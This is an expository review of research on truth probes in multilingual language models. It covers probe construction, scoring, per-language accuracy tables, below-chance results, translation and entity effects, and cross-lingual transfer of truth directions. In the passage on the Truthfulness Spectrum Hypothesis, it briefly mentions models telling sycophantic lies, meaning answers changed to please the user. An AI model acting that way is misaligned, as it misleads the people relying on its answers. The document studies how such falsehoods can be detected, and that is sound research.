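# Shared truth representations across languages in multilingual language models

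## Truth probes, multilingual models and what "shared" could mean

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that reads and writes many languages. It represents text internally as long lists of numbers, which usually differ in a regular way between true and false statements. A small classifier, called a truth probe, can learn this difference from examples. Researchers built the early probes mostly on English text. Whether a probe built on English works at all in German or Hindi is an open empirical question, and the claim that truth is represented "the same in every language" could mean several things, some much stronger than others.

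Labelled true and false statements are plentiful in English but scarce in most other languages. If truth probes transfer across languages, a probe trained on English could detect errors in languages that lack the data to train one. Transfer also bears on the theoretical question of whether multilingual models have a level of concepts that does not depend on the input language.

### One set of weights, many languages

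The models in this literature are almost all transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector of d numbers, where d runs from about a thousand in small models to 8,192 in some models with 70 billion parameters. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention block brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward block processes each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its result, so that at any one token

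h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + f_l,

where h_l is the vector after layer l, a_l is the attention block's contribution and f_l the feed-forward block's. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel: it does no computing of its own, and layers pass information to later layers by adding to it. "Activation" and "hidden state" are two names for its value at one layer and one token.

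After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and those scores become the probabilities of the next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole computation. In models that generate text, a token can't attend to later tokens. This matters for probing because a token's activation can hold information from the tokens before it but not from those after it.

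A multilingual model processes every language with the same matrices, so directions in its residual stream can be compared across languages. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, together with every matrix connected to it, would leave a model's behavior unchanged. Raw directions from two separately trained models are therefore not comparable. Within one model, if truth lay along one direction for English and another for German, a later layer tuned to the English direction would miss the German signal.

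Languages do differ in how much training text they have. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) reports that about 90% of the documents behind Meta's Llama 2 were in English, against roughly 40% of Common Crawl, a large public web archive. Most developers publish no such breakdown, so Takase and Honda had each open-weight model generate 100,000 texts with no prompt and counted the languages. By this estimate, even models designed to be multilingual were trained on a far higher share of English than the web contains. *MrBERT* (2026) does give a breakdown for its encoder, a model that turns text into vectors and does not generate any. Of the encoder's 6.1 trillion training tokens, 4.1 trillion are English, 524 billion Spanish and 0.6 billion Irish, or some 6,500 English tokens for each Irish one.

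"High-resource" and "low-resource" are loose shorthand for these amounts. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models*, classify Indonesian as high-resource and Hindi as low-resource based on the digital text and linguistic resources available in each, not on any model's training data. Performance does not strictly follow the label either. In Takase and Honda's tests on school mathematics problems translated from English, Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 96.0% in English and 84.4% in Swahili but only 75.6% in Japanese.

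### Building a truth probe

The data of Li and colleagues includes the statement "The city of Lyon is in France", which becomes false if "France" is replaced with "Poland". In German, the true and false versions are "Die Stadt Lyon liegt in Frankreich" and "Die Stadt Lyon liegt in Polen". A probe needs hundreds of such pairs, with each statement labelled true or false.

The original English dataset comes from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). They listed cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants and wrote one true and one false sentence about which country each city is in. They drew the incorrect countries in proportion to how often each country occurred in the true sentences. Otherwise, most sentences ending in "China" would be true, and a probe could score well by detecting that word.

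Next, the researcher runs the model on each sentence and records one layer's activation at the last token. The two Lyon sentences are identical up to the word "in", and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so their activations can't differ until the country's name. Marks and Tegmark use the activation at the closing full stop, where information about the whole sentence collects, particularly in their smaller models. The end of the sentence is also the safest place to compare languages, because the country's name isn't always the last word. In Hindi, for example, the verb follows it.

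The probe is usually a logistic regression. It computes

p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

where h is the activation, w is a vector of d weights, b is a single number and p is the probe's estimate that the statement is true. Training adjusts w and b to make the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] as small as possible, where y is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, usually with a small penalty on the length of w. The vector w is the truth direction: moving h along it raises p. A cruder recipe subtracts the mean activation of the false statements from the mean activation of the true ones and uses the result as w.

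The last, indispensable step is to test the probe on statements that were absent from training. Li and colleagues kept a fifth of their 1,496 city statements for testing, which left about 1,200 for training. The activations of one of their models, Gemma 7B, have 3,072 dimensions. With more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate its training set perfectly, even when the labels are random. Multilingual work needs a further safeguard, because a probe trained on the English Lyon pair has in a sense already been trained on the German one. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026), which uses 1,500 claims in eight languages, keeps each claim on the same side of the training-test split in every language.

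In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the probe itself creates the distinction between true and false statements. They replaced the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers, and logistic regression performed at chance on held-out statements about animals. It performed perfectly once they restored the trained weights, so the signal comes from the model's training.

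Probes are often scored by accuracy or AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Accuracy is the share of statements that fall on the correct side of a threshold, normally p = 0.5. AUROC is the probability that a random true statement scores above a random false one. If a probe gives two true statements 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.1, accuracy is 50%, because the statements scored 0.4 and 0.6 fall on the wrong side. AUROC is 0.75, because the true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs. Chance AUROC is 0.5, and a value well below that means the probe's direction is reversed, so false statements tend to score higher than true ones.

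AUROC is also better suited to imbalanced data, which is why Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) chose it in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*. If a model gets 90% of its Bengali questions wrong, a detector that flags every answer as wrong is 90% accurate but has an AUROC of 0.5. The two measures can also diverge across languages when an offset shifts all of one language's scores together.

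Most of the background work in English dates from 2023. Marks and Tegmark tested three sizes of Llama 2 and found that in the two larger ones, a truth direction carried over between unrelated topics. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers correctly labelled more than 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary, which were English sentences with Spanish words in quotation marks. Later results are less uniform. When Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated ones, the probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B and succeeded on all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. More capable models seem to have a consistent truth direction, but not all models do.

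### Three labels under one name

Papers on this subject use "truth" and "truthfulness" for at least three different labels. Keeping them apart matters because a probe can only be as meaningful as its labels.

The label in the Lyon example is statement truth. The sentence is true no matter who wrote it, and so is a correct translation. Marks and Tegmark use only this label. By their definition, a question followed by its right answer has no truth value.

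Answer correctness is a fact about the model, because the label records whether the model correctly answered a question such as "In which country is Lyon?" Translating the question can change the label. Datta and colleagues report that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model correctly named Mertzon as the seat of Irion County in English and German but named other places in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The labels are also noisier outside English. Datta and colleagues count an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer, a rule that agreed with human judgement in over 95% of English cases and over 88% of cases in other languages. Answer-correctness probes often use a different position in the text as well. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) found the signal strongest at the exact tokens of the generated answer. Such a probe may well be detecting how confident the model was when it answered,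 rather than whether a sentence it is given is true.

Some labels apply to questions rather than statements. For example, "When did Google release ChatGPT?" has a false premise, since OpenAI released it. In *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) had annotators correct questions with false premises and add false premises to sound questions. They also collected unanswerable questions about people and things that do not exist. For Lyon, a false-premise question would be "When did Poland found the city of Lyon?", and an unanswerable one would ask about a made-up city. Xiao and colleagues study both kinds of question alongside true and false statements, under the heading of "knowledge boundaries". That grouping is reasonable, but a probe's success at detecting faulty questions does not show that it can detect false statements.

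The choice of label affects what a comparison between languages can prove. In parallel data (the same items in two languages), each item has the same statement-truth label in both languages, so a difference between the English and German probes comes from the language or the translation. Answer-correctness labels differ when the model answers an item correctly in only one language. If an English answer-correctness probe does badly in Bengali, the internal signal may have a different form there, or the model may make different kinds of mistakes.

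### What "shared" could mean

*How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports that in six multilingual models, a linear classifier could identify the language of a text with more than 90% accuracy at every layer after the initial embedding. "Shared" therefore cannot mean that the activations are identical. The English and German sentences about Lyon have different activations, and the average difference between the two languages on the same content is the language offset. The possible findings about truth are listed below, with English and German standing in for any pair of languages.

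| Claim | What it says | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | A probe trained on German separates new German statements | High AUROC on held-out German statements | Chance-level AUROC on facts the model can state in German |
| Alignable | An English probe works on German after a rotation or linear map fitted on parallel data | High scores on held-out statements, lost when the sentence pairs are scrambled | German is readable, yet the corrected English probe stays near chance |
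| Same direction apart from an offset | An English probe works on German after a mean shift alone | The mean shift brings the English probe level with a German one | A rotation adds a large gain on top of the mean shift |
| Directly shared | An English probe works on German with w and b unchanged | Accuracy level with that of a German probe | Accuracy well short of a German probe's |
| Used | The model's answers in both languages depend on the same representation | Pushing activations along one direction changes the verdict in both languages | The push changes the English verdict only |

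A toy example from Ahmad and colleagues shows how truth signals in two languages can be aligned even when they point in different directions. Suppose activations have three coordinates and the model classifies claims by the first. In English, true claims lie at (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0) and false ones at (−2, 1, 0) and (−2, −1, 0), so the first coordinate separates them perfectly. In Arabic, the same true claims lie at (4, 7, 0) and (6, 7, 0) and the false ones at (4, 3, 0) and (6, 3, 0), so the second coordinate separates them instead. Subtracting the Arabic mean, (5, 5, 0), leaves both true and false claims with first coordinates of −1 and 1, so the model still can't distinguish them. Rotating the shifted points by a quarter turn then puts every Arabic claim exactly on its English counterpart.

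If truth is linearly readable in German, some rotation can map the German truth direction onto the English one, because a rotation can map any direction onto any other. Calling the directions "alignable" is therefore informative only because the researcher fits the correction without truth labels. The researcher uses pairs of translations and fits the correction to bring each German sentence as close as possible to its English counterpart. If the truth directions then line up too, truth occupies the same place in both languages relative to everything else the sentences express. Scrambling the pairs is a good control because it destroys the correspondence of content and leaves the rest of the procedure intact.

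An improvement in a probe's score is stronger evidence when the correction is a rotation than when it is an unrestricted linear map. Xiao and colleagues fit an unrestricted linear map by least squares. Such a map can stretch some directions and delete others, so it may raise the score by removing information that interfered with the probe. Ahmad and colleagues fit a rotation, which preserves all distances, so any improvement has to come from reorienting the existing representations.

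*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that a probe can fail to transfer between kinds of truth and lying within one language even though a general direction exists. Training on one kind of data may yield a mixture of general and specific directions, and the specific part interferes with transfer. In the paper's tests, probes for factual truth barely detected sycophantic lies (answers changed to please the user), while a probe trained on all the data together did well on every kind. The same could hold between languages, so failed transfer does not rule out a shared direction. Success after joint training on English and German does not establish one by itself, because a single w can be the sum of an English direction and a German one. A fairer test trains on several languages and tries the probe on one that was left out.

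A truth probe can also fail in a low-resource language for more mundane reasons. The model may be unable to recall that Lyon is in France when the statement is in Burmese, or the machine translation may be bad.

Even when a probe works across languages, a shared representation of truth is not the only possible explanation. "Lyon" is spelled the same in English and German, so a probe that works in both may rely partly on shared tokens. A language in another script is a harder test. The probe may also be responding to the close association between Lyon and France instead of to truth. Negation distinguishes the two, because "The city of Lyon is not in France" keeps the association but is false.

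A probe may find truth information that the model doesn't use. Ahmad and colleagues measure the model's own verdict, or read-out, as the score of the token TRUE minus the score of the token FALSE at the point where it has to answer. A probe on a middle layer may separate the Lyon twins while the read-out does not. Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention. Marks and Tegmark took a vector just long enough to move the average false statement to the average true one, added it to the activations of false English statements, and measured how far the model's verdict moved towards TRUE. Ying and colleagues found that pushing activations along their most general truth direction slightly worsened the model's answers, whereas more specific directions improved them. So a direction can be general and easy for a probe to read even though the model largely doesn't use it.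 The cross-lingual version of the test adds the English vector to the activations of the German sentence "Die Stadt Lyon liegt in Polen". If the verdict stays FALSE but a vector fitted on German statements flips it, the model is relying on something different in German, even if the English probe classifies German statements well.

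## How well truth can be read within each language

Two languages can share a truth direction only if a probe can find one in each of them. Li and colleagues trained and tested a separate probe in each of 16 languages, so no probe had to transfer to another language. Some probes were almost perfect, and others did worse than chance.

### Sixteen languages on small models from 2024

Li and colleagues used Google Translate to translate the 1,496 English city statements into 15 other languages. Before each statement they placed an instruction, also machine-translated, to judge whether it is "Positive or Negative". That wording suits the hotel opinions in their second dataset better than it suits statements of fact. In the Hawaiian version, the instruction is to judge whether the statement is good or not good.

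Li and colleagues then fitted a separate probe for every language, model and layer. The models were three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 and two of Google's first Gemma, with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. The study was presented at a workshop in August 2025, but the models date from early 2024 and were small even then, so the scores are not a guide to what current models encode.

The table gives each probe's accuracy on held-out statements at the model's final layer. Li and colleagues class the nine languages from Oriya down as low-resource.

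| Language | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.8B | Qwen 7B | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| German | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| French | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Indonesian | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Russian | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Chinese | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
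| Oriya | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Hindi | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Burmese | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Hawaiian | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Kannada | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Tamil | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Telugu | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Kazakh | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Turkmen | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

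The choice of model matters about as much as the language. Qwen 7B and Gemma 7B both score 0.99 in English, but across the nine low-resource languages Qwen averages 0.51 and Gemma 0.72. A near-perfect English score is therefore a very poor predictor of the same model's score in Tamil.

Whether a language is high-resource or low-resource also predicts less than the main result suggests. Chinese counts as high-resource, but in Gemma 7B it scores the same as Hindi and lower than Burmese. Script fits some of these exceptions better. Chinese and Russian score lower than German, French, Spanish and Indonesian in every model except the smallest. In Qwen 7B, the only low-resource languages clearly above chance are Hawaiian and Turkmen, which use the Latin alphabet, and Kazakh, which shares Cyrillic with Russian. City names can often keep their English spelling in Latin-script languages, which may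 be enough for the model to recognise them. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation, and with only 16 languages it is no more than plausible.

Accuracy by layer shows the same divide. In English, French and the other high-resource languages, it rises with depth and peaks at around the 11th layer, before the final one, so final-layer scores may understate how accurate a probe could be. This is less likely in low-resource languages such as Oriya and Kannada, where accuracy stays flat or rises slightly across layers. A probe at chance has a more or less arbitrary weight vector, which is a problem for any comparison of these vectors between languages.

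### Why some probes score below chance

A probe that had learned nothing would score about 0.50. Of the 45 scores in low-resource languages, 22 are below 0.50, and the lowest is 0.33, for Burmese in Qwen 0.5B. Chance is a poor explanation for how low some of these scores are. Each test set held about 300 statements, so a guessing probe's score would have a standard error of about 0.03. If every probe were guessing, about one of the 45 scores would be 0.44 or lower, but 16 scores are that low.

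So these probes learned something from the training statements that led to errors on the test statements. The likely cause is that the dataset pairs a true and a false statement for each city. Suppose the true statement about Lyon is in the training set and the false one, "The city of Lyon is in Poland", is in the test set. A probe that can't detect truth in the activations can still reduce its training error by memorising that the Lyon statement is true. It then labels the test statement true as well, because that statement is also about Lyon.

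The size of the effect is easy to estimate. In a random split with 80% of statements in training, about 80% of test statements have their twin in the training set. If memory of the city decides a share m of those cases, always wrongly, and the probe guesses on everything else, its accuracy is

0.5 − 0.4m.

The score of 0.40 for Kannada in Qwen 7B requires m to be 0.25, and the score for Burmese in Qwen 0.5B requires m to be about 0.43. A probe that relied on memory alone would score 0.10.

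This explanation is an inference. Li and colleagues report an 8:2 split but do not mention keeping a city's two statements together. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a study of how to interpret probe scores, offers some support. It trained classifiers on the wording of English truth datasets, without a language model. On a random split of the city statements, the best classifier scored 0.46 (95% interval 0.40 to 0.52). This is below chance, as the explanation predicts, but the interval includes chance. The effect was much clearer when every test statement had a counterpart in training. A classifier trained on the ordinary city statements scored 0.35 on their negations, which repeat each city and country but reverse the label. The study attributes this to memorised pairs of city and country.

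In *The Score Is Not the Structure*, Rahbar (2026) trained probes to tell correct from incorrect verb agreement in 17 languages. Rahbar kept both sentences of each pair together in either the training or the test data, but the probes still scored 0.375 in Hindi and 0.433 in Urdu. This is a reason for caution, because something other than split pairs can evidently push a score below 0.50. The amount of training data doesn't explain the low scores, since the Basque probe had the fewest examples and scored 0.755.

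Whatever the cause, the 0.33 for Burmese is no worse a sign than the 0.47 for Oriya, since the probe found no usable truth signal in either language. If memorised cities are the cause, they may also have lowered some of the middling scores, so the signal for Hawaiian in Qwen 1.8B could be somewhat stronger than its score of 0.60 suggests. Splitting the data so that each city appears in only the training set or only the test set would settle this with little extra work.

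### Larger and newer models

The gap nearly disappears in the best recent probing results, though not for the languages where Li and colleagues found it widest. Ahmad and colleagues fitted linear probes to eight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Averaged over the models, AUROC was 0.935 in English and 0.910 in the other seven languages (Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish). Even in Llama 3.2 3B, which is smaller than Gemma 7B, the Arabic probe reached 0.871, while the model's own judgments of truth in Arabic were close to chance.

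Those numbers are not directly comparable with the table above because they are AUROCs rather than accuracies and come from each model's best layers instead of its last. Depth makes a large difference here too, with probes outside English averaging 0.76 in the lowest 30% of layers and about 0.90 higher up. More importantly, all eight languages have plenty of text online. The results show that a decent model encodes truth about as readably in Polish or Turkish as in English, but they don't change the earlier findings for Oriya and Kannada.

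Hindi is the only language in the bottom half of the table with newer evidence, and that evidence is mixed. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.99 for Hindi-trained probes on Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. However, the test text was Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, and the label was whether the model had answered correctly, so this is only indirect evidence of how well probes can read the truth of statements.

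*Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results, obtained without a probe. It scores each statement by the log-probability a model assigns to it after a prompt describing it as factual, minus the log-probability after a prompt describing it as non-factual. True statements should score higher than false ones. On about 6,000 parallel statements per language, AUROC was 0.78 in English and between 0.70 and 0.73 in French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, but only 0.58 in Hindi and 0.60 in Thai. The best of nine alternative scores reached only 0.64 in Hindi and 0.63 in Thai.

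Srey and colleagues also found the smallest calibration error in Hindi and Thai. Calibration error measures how far a stated confidence is from the actual rate of being right. A score that stays around 50% on a balanced set of statements is well calibrated but useless for telling true statements from false ones, so the low error doesn't show that truth can be read well in these two languages.

These scores all depend on the model's output probabilities, so they can miss information that a probe would find in the middle layers. But they do show that the trouble with Hindi persists in models released after 2024.

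### Bad translations

The signal could be weaker in a low-resource language because the translation is bad, the model has not learned the fact in that language, it does not link the city's name to the city, or its tokenizer splits the name into fragments. A probe's score does not distinguish between these causes, but only some of them would be failures to represent truth.

Translation quality is the easiest explanation to check, because all five models were tested on the same translated statements. A probe on Gemma 7B classifies 81% of the Burmese statements correctly, so they can't be gibberish, and the 44% accuracy on Qwen 7B must come mainly from the model. The same reasoning applies to Hindi, Kannada, Tamil and Telugu, where accuracy is at least 70% on Gemma 7B and never above chance on Qwen 7B.

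In Oriya, by contrast, no model scores above 0.54, so poor translations could be part of the reason. For them to fully explain a score of 0.54, 92% of the translations would have to be ruined, assuming a probe is right on every sound translation and guesses on every ruined one.

Checks on other datasets suggest a much lower error rate. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate question-answering data into French, Bangla and Amharic, and reviewers who manually checked a sample judged 96% of the translations accurate.

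Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Knows No Language*, ran a more demanding comparison using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 English questions that invite popular misconceptions. They had both professionals and Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate it into Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish. The average truthfulness of six instruction-tuned models differed by no more than about one percentage point between the human and machine versions in any language. But in each comparison, about 100 individual answers changed from truthful to untruthful or back. A good machine translator therefore seems safe for averages over hundreds of statements, but not for verdicts on single statements. Neither check covers Google Translate's Oriya.

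### Facts the model does not know

The same benchmark gives a first idea of how much less truthful models are outside English. Calvo Figueras and colleagues tested 12 open models from the Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families. Half were instruction-tuned and half were base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. A fine-tuned judge model marked each answer as truthful or not. The instruction-tuned models averaged 76.5% truthful answers in English, 72.2% in Spanish, 69.1% in Catalan, 67.1% in Galician and 55.1% in Basque, the language with the least text.

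Calvo Figueras and colleagues describe the differences between languages as smaller than they had expected. That description is reasonable for the three Romance languages and for Gemma 2 27B, which scored 84.0% in English and 73.1% in Basque, but it understates the drop for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 71.0% in English and 40.6% in Basque.

The base models appear to contradict this pattern, averaging 46.3% in English and 51.7% in Spanish. This is because TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as a truthful answer, and the base models gave such uninformative replies far more often in Spanish, Catalan and Galician than in English.

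TruthfulQA is an imperfect measure of recall of simple facts, such as where Lyon is, because it tests resistance to myths and many of its questions concern the United States. The gap between English and other languages is much wider for plain factual recall. In *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested five models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on BMLAMA, a benchmark in which a model completes a sentence such as "The capital of Italy is" from a list of candidates. The models chose correctly 58% to 68% of the time in English, but only 36% to 39% on average in the other 16 languages.

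They also measured whether a model's answers agree between languages, using a score called RankC that Jirui Qi, Raquel Fernández and Arianna Bisazza introduced in 2023. For each question, the model ranks the N candidate answers by probability in both languages. RankC compares the two rankings from the top down:

RankC = average over questions of Σ_j w_j · (overlap of the two top-j lists) / j, with w_j = e^(N−j) / Σ_k e^(N−k).

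The weights w_j make agreement on first place count most. Suppose the candidates for Lyon's country are France, Poland and Spain. In English the model ranks them in that order, and in Hindi it ranks Poland first, France second and Spain third. The top-1 lists don't overlap, but the top-2 and top-3 lists contain the same countries. With weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the score is 0.33. If the model gave the same ranking in both languages with Poland first, the score would be 1, because RankC measures agreement and not correctness.

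The five models' RankC scores between English and the other languages were only 0.39 to 0.42 on BMLAMA, but 0.61 to 0.76 on multiple-choice exam questions. RankC depends only on the order of the candidates, so differences in how each language's text is split into tokens should not distort the scores much.

The recall gap may overstate how many of their English facts these models lack in other languages. Ahmad and colleagues drew their claims from an extended version of BMLAMA, and their probes lost only 0.025 AUROC outside English. The comparison with the recall results is rough because the models and languages differ, but telling a true claim from a false one seems to hold up much better across languages than picking the right answer from a list.

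Liu, Qi and colleagues propose a method that trains a model to rank answers similarly in two languages without showing it which answer is correct. The method raised accuracy outside English by 12 to 18 points on BMLAMA, so much of the missing knowledge must already have been in the model.

On the exam questions, however, most of the tested models were at chance in Swahili and Yoruba. For languages with so little text, a good explanation is still that the models don't know the answer or don't understand the question. *KatotohananQA* (2025), which adapts TruthfulQA to Filipino, likewise cites earlier work that found more false claims in low-resource African languages.

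### Names the model does not recognise

A model may have learned that Lyon is in France and still fail to connect the Burmese spelling of Lyon with the city. In *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on 12 models, 17 languages and 2,619 facts. They asked each model to recall each fact in every language and, separately, to translate the names in it. They measured consistency for each of the 136 language pairs by dividing the number of facts the model recalled correctly in both languages by the number it recalled correctly in at least one.

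Consistency correlated with the ability to translate the subject's name, with a coefficient above 0.7 in every model. When a model failed to translate either name in either direction, it recalled the fact in both languages less than 10% of the time.

Recognising names thus looks close to necessary, but good multilingual models rarely fail at it. Across cases that each paired one fact with two languages, Gemma 3 12B failed at consistent recall, meaning recall of the fact in both languages, 36% of the time. It failed on the names in well under 1% of cases. At the other extreme, OLMo 2 1B, a small model trained mainly on English, failed on the names in 41% of cases and on consistent recall in 88%, so names could account for nearly half of its recall failures. The name-failure figures may understate the problem, because one successful translation of either name, in either direction, was enough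 to pass.

As a remedy, Liu, Wang and colleagues also tried adding the English name in brackets after the native one. Average recall rose from 73% to 76% in Gemma 3 12B, from 51% to 58% in Gemma 3 1B, and from 43% to 56% in OLMo 2 13B. The gains were largest in non-Latin scripts.

None of the 17 languages is among the nine that Li and colleagues call low-resource, so the numbers do not apply directly. The small Qwen models probably resemble OLMo more than Gemma 3 12B in how they process Kannada. If so, unrecognised names would explain a good part of both their failure and the advantage of Latin-script languages in the table.

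### Names in too many pieces

Evidence on tokenization is limited. A tokenizer trained on little Oriya or Burmese text splits words in those languages into many short pieces, sometimes single bytes, and the model has to combine the pieces of a city's name before it can recall anything about the city. The splitting also makes inputs longer. Liu, Qi and colleagues left Bengali out of one experiment because its inputs were too long for four A100s, which are standard data-centre processors, but length alone doesn't show that a model understands the text less well.

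Adding the English names in brackets doesn't separate the two explanations either, because an English name is both familiar and short in tokens. The extra gain in non-Latin scripts could come from familiarity or length. A better test would compare city names that take many tokens with names that take few, within one script and using only names the model translates correctly.

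## Training a truth probe in one language and testing it in another

A probe trained on German statements can work well even if the model's representations of truth in German and English are unrelated. To test whether they are related, researchers train a probe on English, keep its weights w and constant b unchanged, and run it on activations from German text. Few studies have done this with truth labels. Their results are mostly encouraging, since probes tend to lose only a few percentage points in a new language. But the largest experiment used questions with false premises instead of statements, and features other than truth also carry over between languages.

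### Negation and the first test on German

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, set out to explain why probes trained only on affirmative English statements may fail on negated ones, as Bao and colleagues also saw in Llama 2 7B. In Gemma 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B, they found that true and false statements separate within a truth subspace of two dimensions. One is a general truth direction, t_G, which works for affirmative and negated statements alike. The other, t_P, reverses under negation. They model an activation as

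a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P,

where μ is the mean activation of the dataset, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one.

The failure follows from the formula. True and false affirmative statements differ by 2(t_G + t_P), and negated ones by 2(t_G − t_P). If a probe uses the first difference as its weight vector, the gap it measures between true and false negated statements is proportional to

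(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

The probe works on negated statements if t_G is longer than t_P and is at chance if the two vectors are equally long. If t_P is longer, the probe labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true.

Which of these happens depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on affirmative city statements at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. From layer 4 to layer 10, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements but had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and t_G only about 10%. They explained equal shares at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, and t_G explained most of it soon after.

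Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace is a transitional stage in the model's processing. This weakens the claim that two dimensions are universal, but it supports the case for a general truth direction, which becomes clearer in deeper layers. *Social Priors* (2026) reports a similar direction in a newer model, Qwen3-32B. Fitted at layer 49 on four sets of 354 statements, the direction had an AUROC of 1.0 on both affirmative and negated statements. On 200 held-out statements it scored between 0.94 and 1.00, even in fine-tuned versions of the model.

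Language could have the same effect as negation. Let d_E be the difference between the mean activations of true and false statements in English, and d_G the same difference in German. An English probe that uses d_E as its weights separates true from false German statements by an amount proportional to d_E · d_G. This is positive when the angle between d_E and d_G is less than 90 degrees, so the probe can transfer even if the two directions differ.

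An English probe can score well on German statements even when the two languages' truth directions are not close. Suppose the true and false German statements lie four standard deviations apart along the German direction, with equal spread in all directions. A German probe then has an AUROC of 0.998. Along an English probe's direction 60 degrees away, the gap is only two standard deviations, but the AUROC is still 0.92. Unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so an AUROC of 0.92 would be good evidence of some overlap between the English and German directions, but poor evidence that they are the same.

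For their test outside English, Bürger and colleagues used affirmative and negated statements in German. Xiao and colleagues cite this test as the only earlier work on the question and describe it as a brief demonstration that English probes generalise to German to a certain extent. German is about the easiest language to choose because it is closely related to English, has plenty of training text, uses the same alphabet and spells many city names the same way. Success in German is therefore weak evidence that an English probe would work in Khmer.

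Including negated statements was a good decision because affirmative statements alone could not have distinguished t_G from t_P. A probe on layer 7 of Llama 3.1 8B might transfer perfectly from affirmative English to affirmative German and still misclassify every negated statement in both languages. This worry is realistic because models also seem to represent negation similarly across languages. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) trained probes to tell negated sentences from affirmative ones in four languages. Probes on middle layers were perfectly accurate, and at the positions chosen for the transfer test they also worked well between most pairs of languages.

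### Eight languages in every combination

Xiao and colleagues ran a much larger transfer experiment on English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Malay, Khmer and Lao. They used the questions with true and false premises introduced earlier, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?" and its corrected counterpart. They took the originals from FreshQA, an English dataset, translated all the questions with GPT-4o and had linguists check the translations. This gave 1,200 questions per language. They kept each question with its counterpart when splitting the data 80–20 into training and test sets, which left about 240 test questions per language.

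Xiao and colleagues trained a linear probe for each layer and language on the activation at the question's last token. They tested each probe unchanged on all eight languages, which gives 64 scores per layer. The main models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

These scores concern premises, not statements. Xiao and colleagues also translated a well-known English set of true and false statements into seven languages, giving 6,085 statements in each of eight languages. But they used these only for a plot made with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups. True and false statements separated in the plot across languages and topics. However, Xiao and colleagues had fitted the method to all eight languages at once, so the plot did not test it on a language left out of the fitting.

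#### Transfer by layer

Probes transferred poorly between languages in the lowest layers, best in the middle or upper-middle layers, and less well again towards the end. In Qwen2.5-7B, transfer was worst at layer 3 and best at layer 19. In Llama, it peaked somewhat earlier, around the middle of the model. The pattern held in models of up to 72 billion parameters, with and without instruction tuning.

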